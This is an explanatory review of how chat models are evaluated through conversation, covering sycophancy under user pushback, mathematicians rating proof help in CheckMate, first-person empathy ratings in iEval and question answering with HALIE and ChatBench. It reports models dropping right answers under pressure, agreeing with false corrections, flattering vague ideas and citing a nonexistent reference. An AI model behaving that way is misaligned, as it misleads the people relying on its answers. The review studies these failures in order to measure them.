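A persuasive argument is harder to resist than bare doubt. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved probability exercises after the user had suggested a wrong answer. When the suggestion came with a faulty solution written by another model, performance fell by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting the suggestion. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models without a suggestion, but among the most easily misled when it came with a model-written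 solution. Unlike bare doubt, however, a wrong solution adds something to the conversation, and the model has to find the flaw in it.

### Including objections that are right

A test that only counts abandoned answers gives the best score to a model that never changes an answer, even a wrong one. In the FlipFlop results, GPT-4 was almost three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. PaLM-Bison barely distinguished between them, changing 12.5% of its wrong answers and 9.7% of its right ones. Yet PaLM-Bison lost slightly less accuracy than GPT-4, 5.5 points compared with 6.4.

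SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, records changes from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval's overall rate of "sycophancy", or undue agreement with the user, is near 58%, and most of these changes are from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes this total because it combines cases where a model accepts a valid correction with cases where it gives in to pressure.

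A model may also correct an error in such a test without using any judgment. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the SycEval method to GSM8K and medical questions. The user defends the correct answer if the first answer was wrong, and a plausible wrong answer invented by a model if it was right. A model that copies whatever answer the user names would correct every error and abandon every right answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that naming a target answer, and even the position of the formatting instructions, changes how often models give in on SycEval, so comparisons between models need identical templates.

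Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, separate the two cases. They put 327 questions to a model and have 17 challengers, most of them other language models, respond to its answers by arguing for their own, which may be right or wrong. The table compares how often two models and two simple strategies ended with the right answer.

| | Model right, challenger wrong | Model wrong, challenger right | Average |
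|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always accept the objection | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3% | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.1% | 93.2% | 59.2% |

The average of the two columns doesn't reward a model for always keeping its answer or always changing it. Gemma accepts almost every good objection but also most bad ones, so it scores only 9 points higher than a model that ignores the arguments.

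Models give in partly because the objection comes from a user. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected pairs of conflicting answers in which the tested model was right about half the time. They presented the opposing answer either as a user's reply or side by side with the model's own answer for the model to pick the better one. Models chose the opposing answer more often when it came as a user's reply. They also gave in more readily to casual remarks than to formal criticism, even when the remarks offered hardly any reasons.

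Training a model for accuracy alone doesn't stop it from abandoning right answers. Abbasloo and Cheng trained versions of Qwen and Gemma this way, and they gave up right answers about as often as before. In Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, the model answers, argues against its answer without seeing the correct one, judges that argument and answers again. It loses half a point if it abandons a right answer or rejects a correct objection. When eleven leading models challenged their answers, the versions trained with this method abandoned right answers less often than conventionally trained ones, by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma.

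## CheckMate: mathematicians rate the help they receive

Most of the tests described so far score only whether the model reaches the right answer, and many of them use a simulated user. Collins and colleagues built CheckMate, a platform where people talk to a model and then rate each of its replies. In April 2023 they used it to study how well three OpenAI models helped people prove theorems. Human ratings suit this task because a program can't easily grade a proof written in ordinary language, and a reply that falls short of a proof may still help someone find one.

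### How a session worked

The researchers chose 54 undergraduate problems from ProofWiki, a website that collects proofs, with nine each from algebra, linear algebra, group theory, number theory, probability and topology. One problem is to prove that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean.

Participants picked a topic, read a problem and rated how confident they were that they could solve it alone. They could then have up to 20 exchanges with a model and ask whatever they liked. The model received the problem only if they typed it in, which some did not realize. Afterwards they rated every reply on two scales from 0 to 6. On the correctness scale, 6 means completely correct, 1 means completely wrong or nonsensical, and 0 means the reply contains no mathematics. On the helpfulness scale, 0 means actively harmful, 3 means the reply would neither help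 nor hurt, and 6 means definitely helpful. Participants who could already solve the problem had to rate how helpful the reply would be to an undergraduate seeing the problem for the first time.

Participants then repeated this with the other two models, using a different problem each time. The three models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4 and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had not optimized for conversation. They appeared in random order without their names. At the end, participants looked back at all three conversations and ranked the models as mathematical assistants, with ties allowed.

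Collins and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, through mailing lists and personal contacts. The volunteers produced 25 entries with 261 turns. The researchers published the interaction traces and ratings as a dataset called MathConverse. Participants sent each model 3.4 messages on average and never more than 12, so no one reached the limit of 20.

### Correct replies and helpful ones

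Participants preferred the two chat models to InstructGPT. They ranked GPT-4 first most often and never last. Across all replies, ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that either rating perfectly predicts the other. People are therefore unlikely to consider a model a good assistant if it makes many mathematical mistakes.

Some replies were exceptions. One from GPT-4 scored 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned the rank–nullity theorem, which the participant could use to write one. Other replies were correct but not very helpful, often because they were too long. When a participant asked how to find a certain polynomial, GPT-4 listed four general steps, such as determining the degree and identifying any known roots, and then asked for more specific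 information.

The correlation probably overstates how closely correctness and helpfulness are related. The same person gave both ratings for a reply, so a good overall impression could raise both. Some people also give higher ratings than others, which increases the correlation when researchers pool everyone's ratings. Helpfulness here is the rater's opinion of what would help a student, and the study did not score whether participants ended up with a valid proof.

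### What people asked, and when they stopped

Collins and colleagues sorted the messages into ten types. Four types made up more than 90% of first messages: a request for a definition, a general question about the mathematics, a copy of the whole problem, or a request for help with a single step. People who had rarely or never used an AI system were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or for help with a single step.

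The second message was often different because participants had a reply to react to. They corrected mistakes, or asked why the model had taken a step or what a symbol meant. Others asked for an example, or whether a result still held when p was not prime. One participant pointed out that a polynomial of degree 2 with two roots was not a counterexample, and asked for a polynomial with more roots than its degree. (Over the real numbers there is none, apart from the zero polynomial.) A test with only one turn would have missed most of these requests.

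Definitions received some of the highest ratings, while replies to corrections received low ratings. People send a correction only after something has gone wrong, so these replies come disproportionately from problems that were hard for the models. The low ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that corrections confused the models.

Some conversations fell into what the researchers call "frustration cycles". The user corrected an error, and the model apologized but gave another answer without the necessary correction. This could go on for several turns until the user gave up. Participants tended to stop when they rated both correctness and helpfulness above 4, or both below 2.

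Average ratings fell as conversations went on, perhaps partly because people who got a good answer early had already left. Some participants also stopped for reasons unrelated to the last reply. In comments that Collins and colleagues collected about a month later, one said they had at first given each model three messages to be fair, and another said they had stopped once they had seen enough to judge what the models could do.

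### Wrong proofs rated as correct

The most serious problem with the ratings is that some participants could not tell whether a proof was right. Collins and colleagues found that some people who doubted they could solve a problem rated a wrong reply 6 for correctness. William Hart, a mathematician and one of the researchers, reviewed three of these replies. One gave a polynomial the wrong degree, one treated every term of a sum as divisible by 4, and one claimed that a matrix had to equal its own transpose.

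Mistakes like these are easy to miss in a fluent proof. Hart saw a similar one when he asked GPT-4 to prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no integer solutions for n and m greater than 1. Since a must be odd, GPT-4 sensibly wrote it as 2k + 1 and expanded (2k + 1)ⁿ, but then dropped the 1 at the beginning of the equation. When Hart asked it to check its work, GPT-4 produced a new proof with a different error, treating every term after the first as divisible by 4. For a = 3 and n = 3, the expansion is 1 + 6 + 12 + 8, and 6 is not divisible by 4.

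One participant described being misled in the same way. The model gave a false estimate for approximating numbers by fractions, and the participant noticed the error only when reviewing the conversation at the end. This participant also admitted to often being too lazy to check long proofs. Others looked up facts elsewhere before rating a reply.

The researchers don't report how often participants rated wrong replies as correct, so we can't adjust the results for these errors. The errors could also inflate the correlation of 0.83. If people who can't check a proof judge it by how convincing it sounds, they will probably rate a convincing but wrong proof as both correct and helpful. Collins and colleagues suggest sending the interaction traces to outside experts, which would show how often participants misjudged correctness. Outsiders are less able than participants to judge helpfulness. iEval,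 another study with human raters, examines this difference directly.

### How far the comparison of models holds

Only 15 complete rankings of the three models remained for analysis. Five contained ties, including one that tied all three models. Even so, GPT-4 never came last, which is unlikely to be luck. If people ranked the three models at random without ties, a given model would avoid last place in all 15 rankings about 0.2% of the time.

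That calculation assumes 15 different people. To protect privacy, the researchers stored no participant identifiers, so one volunteer could have submitted several entries. Without identifiers, they also cannot correct for generous or strict raters across entries.

A bigger concern for the correctness ratings is that participants worked on a different problem with each model. This kept them from carrying over what they had learned from one model to the next, but a model could do well because it got an easier problem. The table gives the average correctness ratings that Collins and colleagues report for each topic, with the number of problems in parentheses.

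| Topic | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 (2) | 4.6 (4) | 3.7 (3) |
| Group theory | 1.8 (2) | 4.0 (2) | 3.8 (3) |
| Linear algebra | 3.1 (7) | 5.3 (6) | 5.7 (7) |
| Number theory | 3.2 (5) | 3.6 (6) | 3.2 (5) |
| Probability | 3.6 (5) | 4.2 (5) | 4.9 (6) |
| Topology | 4.5 (3) | 4.7 (4) | 5.6 (3) |

InstructGPT did best in algebra, where it faced only two problems. ChatGPT beat GPT-4 in three of the six topics. If every topic counts equally, the averages are 3.5 for InstructGPT, 4.4 for ChatGPT and 4.5 for GPT-4. The ratings support the claim that the chat models were more accurate than InstructGPT, but they show little difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 had a somewhat larger lead in helpfulness, 4.1 to 3.8.

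A fairer design would give every problem to every model, with different participants for each pairing. But 54 problems and three models make 162 pairings, and the volunteers completed only about 78 conversations. Two of the number theory problems were also misstated. The researchers left them in after learning of the errors, to see whether anyone would notice, but experienced participants tended to correct the statements in their heads. GPT-4 identified the flaw in one problem, where the equation nˣ + nʸ = nᶻ has the trivial solution n = 0, but no model identified the flaw in the other.

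### Experts test GPT-4's limits

Ratings show how satisfied people were but give little information about why a model failed, so three of the researchers also questioned GPT-4 at length. Hart worked on number theory, including the nested square roots discussed under hints. The other two were Wenda Li, a computer scientist who specializes in formal mathematics, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist.

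Li wanted to know whether GPT-4 had merely memorized its proofs, so he changed the problems after it had solved them. GPT-4 proved Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be more than k standard deviations from its mean. Li then asked whether the proof still worked for particular values of k, and GPT-4 correctly rejected √2 − 2, which is negative. It could also tell which assumptions another proof needed. Li concluded that in some simple cases GPT-4 had an understanding that went beyond memorization. But it was easy to unsettle, as in the experiments on pushback. When Li asked whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is greater than 0, GPT-4 apologized and said that the value was 0. (It is about 0.34.)

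Gowers looked for the limits of what GPT-4 could do by asking unusual questions and then making them slightly harder. He asked for a set of at least five primes in which the number of elements equals the smallest element. GPT-4 correctly answered 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. This is an odd choice, since the obvious answer is 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Its numbers are evenly spaced, and Gowers suspected that its training data included them in articles about evenly spaced primes.

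He then asked for at least six primes. GPT-4 gave six primes starting from 7 and wrote that they met the condition, although the number of primes was 6 and the smallest was 7. Adding the next prime, 29, would have solved the problem. When Gowers pointed out the error, GPT-4 first tried to explain why no such set could exist, and it still had no correct answer several turns later.

GPT-4 also gave false reasons for true results. It correctly found that the integral of x² − 1/3 from −1 to 1 is zero. When Gowers asked for a simple reason, it replied that the function was odd, so its values at x and −x cancel out, and gave a false proof. That is the usual reason such an integral is zero, but this function is even. Gowers concluded that GPT-4 tended to start with a familiar example and justify it afterwards, instead of working out what the answer had to look like. Asking it to describe a strategy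 first helped only a little.

Each of these studies reflects one expert's choice of questions, and Gowers was looking for the point where GPT-4 broke down, so they don't measure how often it failed on ordinary problems. Unlike ratings, they do show that a model may answer a question correctly and then fail after a small change to it.

### Mathematicians and newer models

Two years later, Gowers described working with GPT-4's successors in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists. By then he was using GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro for his own research. The models found relevant papers, solved small, well-defined problems within seconds, and explained why some of his ideas could not work.

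In one case, Gowers needed to show that a certain set of functions was compact, which roughly means that every infinite sequence from the set has a subsequence that converges. GPT-5 found a proof in 22 seconds, using a lemma he had never heard of. He estimates this saved him one to three hours. A student then noticed that the condition defining the set was too strict to be useful, so Gowers asked about a looser one. GPT-5 replied that the resulting set was not compact and gave a counterexample.

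Gowers believed the counterexample, which was wrong, and began to doubt it only while writing his account of the episode. GPT-5 Pro then explained why the counterexample failed and argued that the set was compact after all. In support, it first cited a reference that didn't exist, then a real and highly relevant paper whose authors it got wrong. Evidently, experienced mathematicians, like the inexperienced users of CheckMate, can accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible.

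The models helped more with specific ideas than with vague ones. Gowers had three ideas for building graphs that look random but lack large groups of mutually connected points, and GPT-5 Pro quickly found a weakness in each. But when he offered vaguer ideas, the models tended to tell him that they worked and to fill in details that turned out to be wrong. He compared the models to a knowledgeable research supervisor whose suggestions are useful but don't yet merit joint authorship.

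Other accounts from this period are similar. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reviews several papers by mathematicians who used GPT models, and finds that the models were good at suggesting ideas and counterexamples but people typically had to verify the proofs. Verifying them can take a lot of work. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) cites one project in which about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong, and another in which GPT-5 skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. Both projects still led to new theorems. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes a conversation in which the mathematician must repeatedly correct the model. This doesn't necessarily save time, but it can turn up ideas the author had dismissed as implausible.

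*The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes a two-month collaboration with several AI assistants that proved new results about the error in Hermite quadrature, a method for approximating integrals. The paper is unusually open about what went wrong, including the dead ends and the difficulty of checking the proofs. Most mathematicians don't write a paper about a collaboration that produced nothing, so case studies like these can't show how often such collaborations succeed. They also lack CheckMate's blind comparison between models.

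*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which AI agents search the literature, run calculations and try to prove theorems in a shared workspace that keeps track of failed ideas. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems. Rating every reply, as in CheckMate, makes less sense when agents do long stretches of work between messages. A mathematician would need to rate the finished work and the time it took to check.

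### From assistance to the Riemann hypothesis

Models advanced quickly during 2026. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026) called the results "extraordinarily impressive" in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, but did not think that models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he argued, they would have produced many more results, given their speed. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that by October a model could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

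On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof was released without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a statement titled *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

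By Alpöge's account, the work began as a collaboration and ended with Claude far ahead. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar setting in the real problem. Claude then supplied much of what was missing, including theory in which Alpöge is not an expert. The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since student days and works for the company that makes Claude, so other mathematicians shouldn't expect the same experience.

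In CheckMate, people who could not solve a problem had no reliable way to judge a proof of it. Alpöge released this proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, but independent computer checks confirmed that it was correct. A proof like this one no longer needs a person to rate its correctness. People still have to judge how helpful it is, because Lean can't check whether a proof helps anyone understand the problem. Alpöge expects much simpler versions to follow and still intends to write a proper explanation for other mathematicians.

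## iEval: the person who had the conversation does the rating

*iEval* (Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu, 2022) asked people to rate chatbots they had just talked to about an emotional event. This is a first-person rating, while a third-party rating comes from someone who only reads the conversation. The study had participants rate their own conversations because nobody can check whether a reply made someone feel understood in the way a mathematician can check a proof that a CheckMate participant rated as correct.

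### Why the reader may be the wrong judge

Most tests of empathetic chatbots at the time showed a judge a fixed piece of conversation and one reply from each bot. These tests couldn't reveal problems that develop over several turns, such as repetition. Some researchers had begun to use whole conversations, but they had one group of people hold the conversations and another judge them.

Svikhnushina and colleagues objected that emotions are too subjective for an outside observer to rate. If a hotel guest complains about a cold room, an observer who likes cool rooms may underestimate how much it matters to the guest. The conversations in earlier tests also tended to start with a greeting and continue as pleasant small talk, which gave the bots little chance to respond to someone in distress.

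### Eight conversations per person

In iEval, each participant receives an emotion and a short description of a situation, and plays the person in it. In one scenario, the emotion is "devastated" and the person has failed a math test by one percentage point. The researchers took 480 scenarios from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations in which people describe times when they felt a particular emotion. They supplied the first message to help participants get into the role. Participants wrote their later messages themselves, and each conversation ended after the bot's third reply.

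After each conversation, participants rated the bot from 1 to 5 on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and whether its replies made sense. Once they had talked to all four bots, they sorted them into Bad (1 point), Okay (2) and Good (3), with ties allowed. Because each person compares the bots with one another, sorting reduces the effect of generous and strict raters, which CheckMate could not correct for. The bots appeared under color names, and their order varied systematically between participants.

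The 240 participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each talked to all four bots about one positive and one negative scenario, which gave 1,920 conversations. Each participant told every bot the same two stories, whereas CheckMate's participants brought a different problem to each model. The drawback is that iEval's participants may have put less effort into a story by the fourth telling.

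### How the bots ranked

All four bots are tiny by current standards. Their developers trained them all on EmpatheticDialogues, after first training three of them on other text.

| Bot | Parameters | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 90 million | 1.5 billion Reddit comments | Best overall, but weaker in negative scenarios |
| MEED | 40 million | 1 million film and TV dialogues | Ahead of Plain in positive scenarios |
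| Plain | 40 million | Same as MEED | Ahead of MEED in negative scenarios |
| MIME | 18 million | None | Last in both |

MIME often gave a passable first reply and then lost coherence. When a participant playing a frightened woman mentioned strange noises in her house, MIME replied "oh my goodness, that is not good". Two turns later it told her, "i am sure that you are a good feeling".

MEED was rated above Plain in positive conversations and below it in negative ones. The researchers think that people enjoy questions when they share good news, but that when they are upset, a slightly irrelevant question feels worse than a bland reply. In one scenario, people are firing guns near the speaker's home. MEED kept asking what kind of guns they were until the participant wrote, "What does that matter?" Plain replied twice, in the same words, that it didn't like guns either. MEED's conversation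 was rated Bad and Plain's Okay.

The question counts support this explanation only in negative scenarios, where MEED averaged 1.89 questions per conversation and Plain averaged 1.68. Both averaged 1.78 in positive scenarios, so extra questions can't be why MEED did better there. MEED was also less repetitive, which may have mattered more.

Blender often talked about itself. When the participant with the failed math test said they were upset, it replied that it was thinking of going back to school. Svikhnushina and colleagues suspect that this hurt its ratings in negative scenarios. But in the 50 Blender conversations they examined, the third reply was at least partly about Blender in 14 of 25 positive scenarios and 10 of 25 negative ones. Their explanation works only if people mind such remarks more when they are upset.

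### What the regression weights mean

To see which qualities went with a good ranking, the researchers fitted an ordinal regression, which predicts an ordered category (here Bad, Okay or Good) from several ratings. The weights were 1.01 for making sense, 0.35 for empathy, −0.32 for repetitiveness, 0.21 for politeness and 0.18 for likability.

In the usual logistic form of this model, raising one rating by a point while the others stay the same multiplies the odds of a better category by e to the power of that rating's weight. One more point for making sense multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise an even chance of a better category to 73%. One more point for empathy multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which would raise an even chance to 59%. One more point for repetitiveness would lower an even chance to 42%.

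These weights describe associations and, as in CheckMate, a person's overall impression may have affected every rating. Nearly all replies from current models make sense, so despite its large weight, making sense would explain little about which of these models people prefer.

### Outsiders rate the same conversations

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) had three outsiders read and rate each of the 1,920 conversations. The table compares the results using the F statistic, which measures the differences between groups relative to random variation. A value near 1 means no detectable effect.

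| Effect on the overall rating | Participants | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Which bot it was | 257.92 | 85.12 |
| Positive or negative scenario | 43.17 | 0.87 |
| Interaction between the two | 9.80 | 1.43 |

Outsiders could still tell good bots from bad ones, but their ratings no longer showed an effect of emotional context or its interaction with the choice of bot, including the switch between MEED and Plain. A developer who relied on those ratings would not have learned that Blender does worse with people who are upset.

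Part of the reason is that the outsiders' ratings were noisy. On a scale up to 1, their agreement with one another was only 0.11 for the overall rating and 0.05 for politeness. They also worked fast, averaging 7.6 minutes per task. Judging from the totals, each task had eight conversations, so they spent less than a minute on average reading and rating each one.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the missing effect of context. The F value for the choice of bot fell by about two thirds. If the value for context had fallen by the same proportion, it would still have been clearly significant, at around 14. The outsiders therefore seem to have missed something specific about how it feels to receive these replies when the story is sad. The evidence on the interaction is weaker, because a third of its F value of 9.80 is only slightly above the threshold for significance.

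For individual conversations, the outsiders' ratings correlated at 0.32 with the participants' own. GPT-4 read the same transcripts with detailed instructions, and its ratings correlated at 0.59, so the transcripts contained more evidence of how participants felt than the human readers picked up. If Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the three outsiders' ratings, the standard correction for noise would raise 0.32 to roughly 0.6, so a much larger panel might have done as well as GPT-4. Even then, most of the variation in participants' ratings would remain unexplained.

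In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern outside chatbot conversations. They asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had others label the same posts. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race got an average F1 score of 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these got 0.28. Language models got 0.40. Readers are evidently poor at recognizing what a text's writer felt, and models are somewhat better but still often wrong.

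### What acted emotion cannot show

Participants in iEval were paid $2.50 to imagine someone else's situation for about 20 minutes. Their irritation at a bot that kept asking about guns may well have been real, because the bot was ignoring what they wrote. But they weren't devastated or afraid themselves, so their ratings can't show whether a reply would comfort someone who was. They also knew only the few facts in the description, while someone with a real problem knows its history and can tell when advice doesn't fit.

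Many newer studies still use imagined situations or outside judges. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people read a response to an assigned scenario of verbal harassment. For emotional validation, they gave GPT-4o an average of 5.25 and mental health professionals 4.07. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, has judges compare two replies to a fixed conversation, which is close to the design iEval was meant to replace. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies, reports that 13 found AI significantly more empathetic than human professionals, but the ratings came from proxies instead of the patients themselves.

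Participants' own ratings sometimes disagree with such results. *The Illusion of Empathy* analyzes 155 conversations in which people rated GPT-based chatbots higher than human partners for conversation quality but lower for empathy. The tasks and models differed from those in the health studies, so the change of rater may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

### Real problems and newer models

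*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) used people's own concerns instead of acted scenarios. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with one of four assistants built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. About 44% of the conversations were information tasks such as writing, 30% concerned personal issues and 26% problems at work. After each conversation, participants rated every reply on seven aspects of empathy, including whether the assistant recognized their feelings and remembered what they had said.

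Conversations with even one poor reply got an overall empathy rating 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the assistant, the topic and the participant's traits. One participant was worried about several projects at once, and the assistant sent seven suggestions for being more productive. When the participant called this overwhelming, the assistant apologized and sent three more. The participant rated that reply Poor and called the empathy superficial.

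Some ratings would have been hard for any reader to predict. Another participant saw a disclaimer that some examples were simplified, and took it as a sign that the assistant had considered the request from several angles. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the participants' ratings from the transcripts on a five-level scale. Its estimates correlated with the real ratings at 0.37, and it chose the right level 48.7% of the time. Always choosing "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time, because most participants were satisfied.

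The best recent test with real emotions is in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner regardless of this preference and told them which kind it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human was another participant. Each pair exchanged messages for five minutes, and the analysis included ratings from 944 people.

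Participants who chose the AI and got it gave their conversations higher ratings for empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wanting to continue than people with a human partner did. Those who wanted a human but got the AI were slightly more satisfied than people with a human partner, but their ratings on the other three measures were no higher. Yet a judge model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had chosen an AI.

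First-person ratings therefore partly reflect what people want and expect from a partner. Someone reading the transcript can't see this, and a developer can't change it by rewriting the replies. The judge may have missed some real differences, since GPT-4o predicted users' ratings so poorly in SENSE-7. Preferences also weren't randomly assigned, so people who chose the AI may have differed in other ways. The human partners were untrained strangers, so the results don't show how an AI compares with a friend or a therapist.

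### When users don't notice

Users can also overlook differences that are plain in the text. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a GPT-4o fitness coach that differed in how much empathy they expressed. Thirteen people used all three over six weeks. Their average empathy ratings were 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96, too close to distinguish statistically, and some gave their highest rating to the version instructed not to be empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 237 of the conversations, rated that version clearly less empathetic. In interviews, some participants said they didn't care whether a fitness coach was empathetic.

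The researchers argue that empathy helped anyway, because people's intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster with the most empathetic version. With 13 participants, many different measures and a result that only just reached significance (p = 0.031), that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison of ratings is still useful because it shows that a judge model's ratings and a user's may measure different things. The judge model's ratings depend on whether warmth and understanding are expressed, while the user's depend on whether those expressions made an impression.

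A reply can also feel supportive without being good for the person. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) generated about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model agreed more often with the writer's view of who was to blame or what had caused the problem when prompted to act as a close friend, and more often offered another way to see the situation when prompted to act as a therapist. Ordinary raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, and noticed only 60% of the cases in which two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply had endorsed the writer's view.

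Ordinary readers may simply be more lenient than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. The raters in the study by Chi and colleagues were also outsiders who saw single replies, so the people being replied to might have judged differently. But because an overly agreeable reply would be agreeing with them, they would probably have found the problem even harder to notice.

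## People answering questions with a model's help

A chatbot's help with answering a question is easier to score than its help with comforting someone, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers can therefore check whether people do best with the model that has the best single-turn score. In the main studies they usually do, but that model's lead can shrink a lot, and people who use a strong model often do worse than the model does alone.

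### Three scores for the same questions

Person-alone accuracy is the share of questions that people answer correctly without a model, and joint accuracy is the share that people answer correctly after consulting the model. Model-alone accuracy is the model's single-turn score on the same questions. Subtracting person-alone accuracy from joint accuracy shows how much the model helps, while subtracting model-alone accuracy from joint accuracy shows whether the person adds anything.

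Suppose a person alone gets 50% of questions right, a model alone gets 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Someone who copies every answer from the model scores 80%. At least one of the two is right on 90% of the questions (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), so someone who always knew which answer to trust would score 90%. Both are right on 40%, so someone who chose the wrong answer whenever only one was right would score 40%. Joint accuracy can therefore be higher than both separate scores or lower than both, even if the conversation doesn't change what the model answers.

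### HALIE: quizzes and crosswords

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues introduced a framework called HALIE and used it to compare four early models. They collected 1,015 interaction traces from five tasks: chatting about social situations, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, summarizing texts and writing metaphors. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Davinci was GPT-3 without this training, and Jumbo came from AI21 Labs.

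In the quiz, 342 people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half of them with help from one model. The model saw only the latest message, so people could rephrase a question but couldn't refer back to anything they had said.

| Model | Joint accuracy | Messages per question | Helpfulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.78 | 4.60 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 2.32 | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 2.57 | 3.84 |
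| Davinci | 48% | 2.66 | 3.52 |

In some subjects, the models ranked differently alone than with users. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the worst model alone, yet its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best results. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suspect that people used the models to look up related facts instead of asking for the answer directly.

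They also say that such reversals were in the minority, and even these may be partly due to chance. Each subject had only six questions, and each model working alone answered each question once, so one more correct answer would have raised that model's score in the subject by 17 percentage points.

People also adapted to their model during the quiz. One Davinci user found that typing "cancer is caused by" and letting the model finish the sentence worked better than asking what causes cancer. Others learned to include the answer options in their prompts. A single-turn test with fixed wording leaves out this learning, which may help a weak model more than a strong one.

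For the crosswords, 350 people were asked to spend at least half an hour on a puzzle with a model as their teammate. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful, at 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.27 or less for the other models. But its users filled in significantly more correct letters in only one of the five puzzles, and did significantly worse in another. TextBabbage was rated second most helpful, but its users had the lowest accuracy, with 47% of letters correct.

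Lee and colleagues think that fluent misinformation misled people. When someone asked which vice president had resigned, TextDavinci named Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. Asked for the two vice presidents who resigned, it correctly named Spiro Agnew but repeated Nixon. CheckMate's participants made a similar mistake when they rated wrong proofs as correct. Ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how accurately people answer with a model's help.

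### ChatBench: the same questions with and without a person

HALIE's quiz used just 30 questions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used 396 MMLU questions on conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics. They randomly assigned each of the 650 people in the main study to GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, without telling them which. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with the model, and earned $5 plus 10 cents for every correct answer.

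Some participants could consult the model immediately, while others first had to give their own answer. To measure the model's accuracy alone, the researchers sent it each full question with its four options 50 times, without limiting the length of its response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For participants who could consult the model immediately, this is joint accuracy.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Together | Person alone | Llama alone | Together |
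|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

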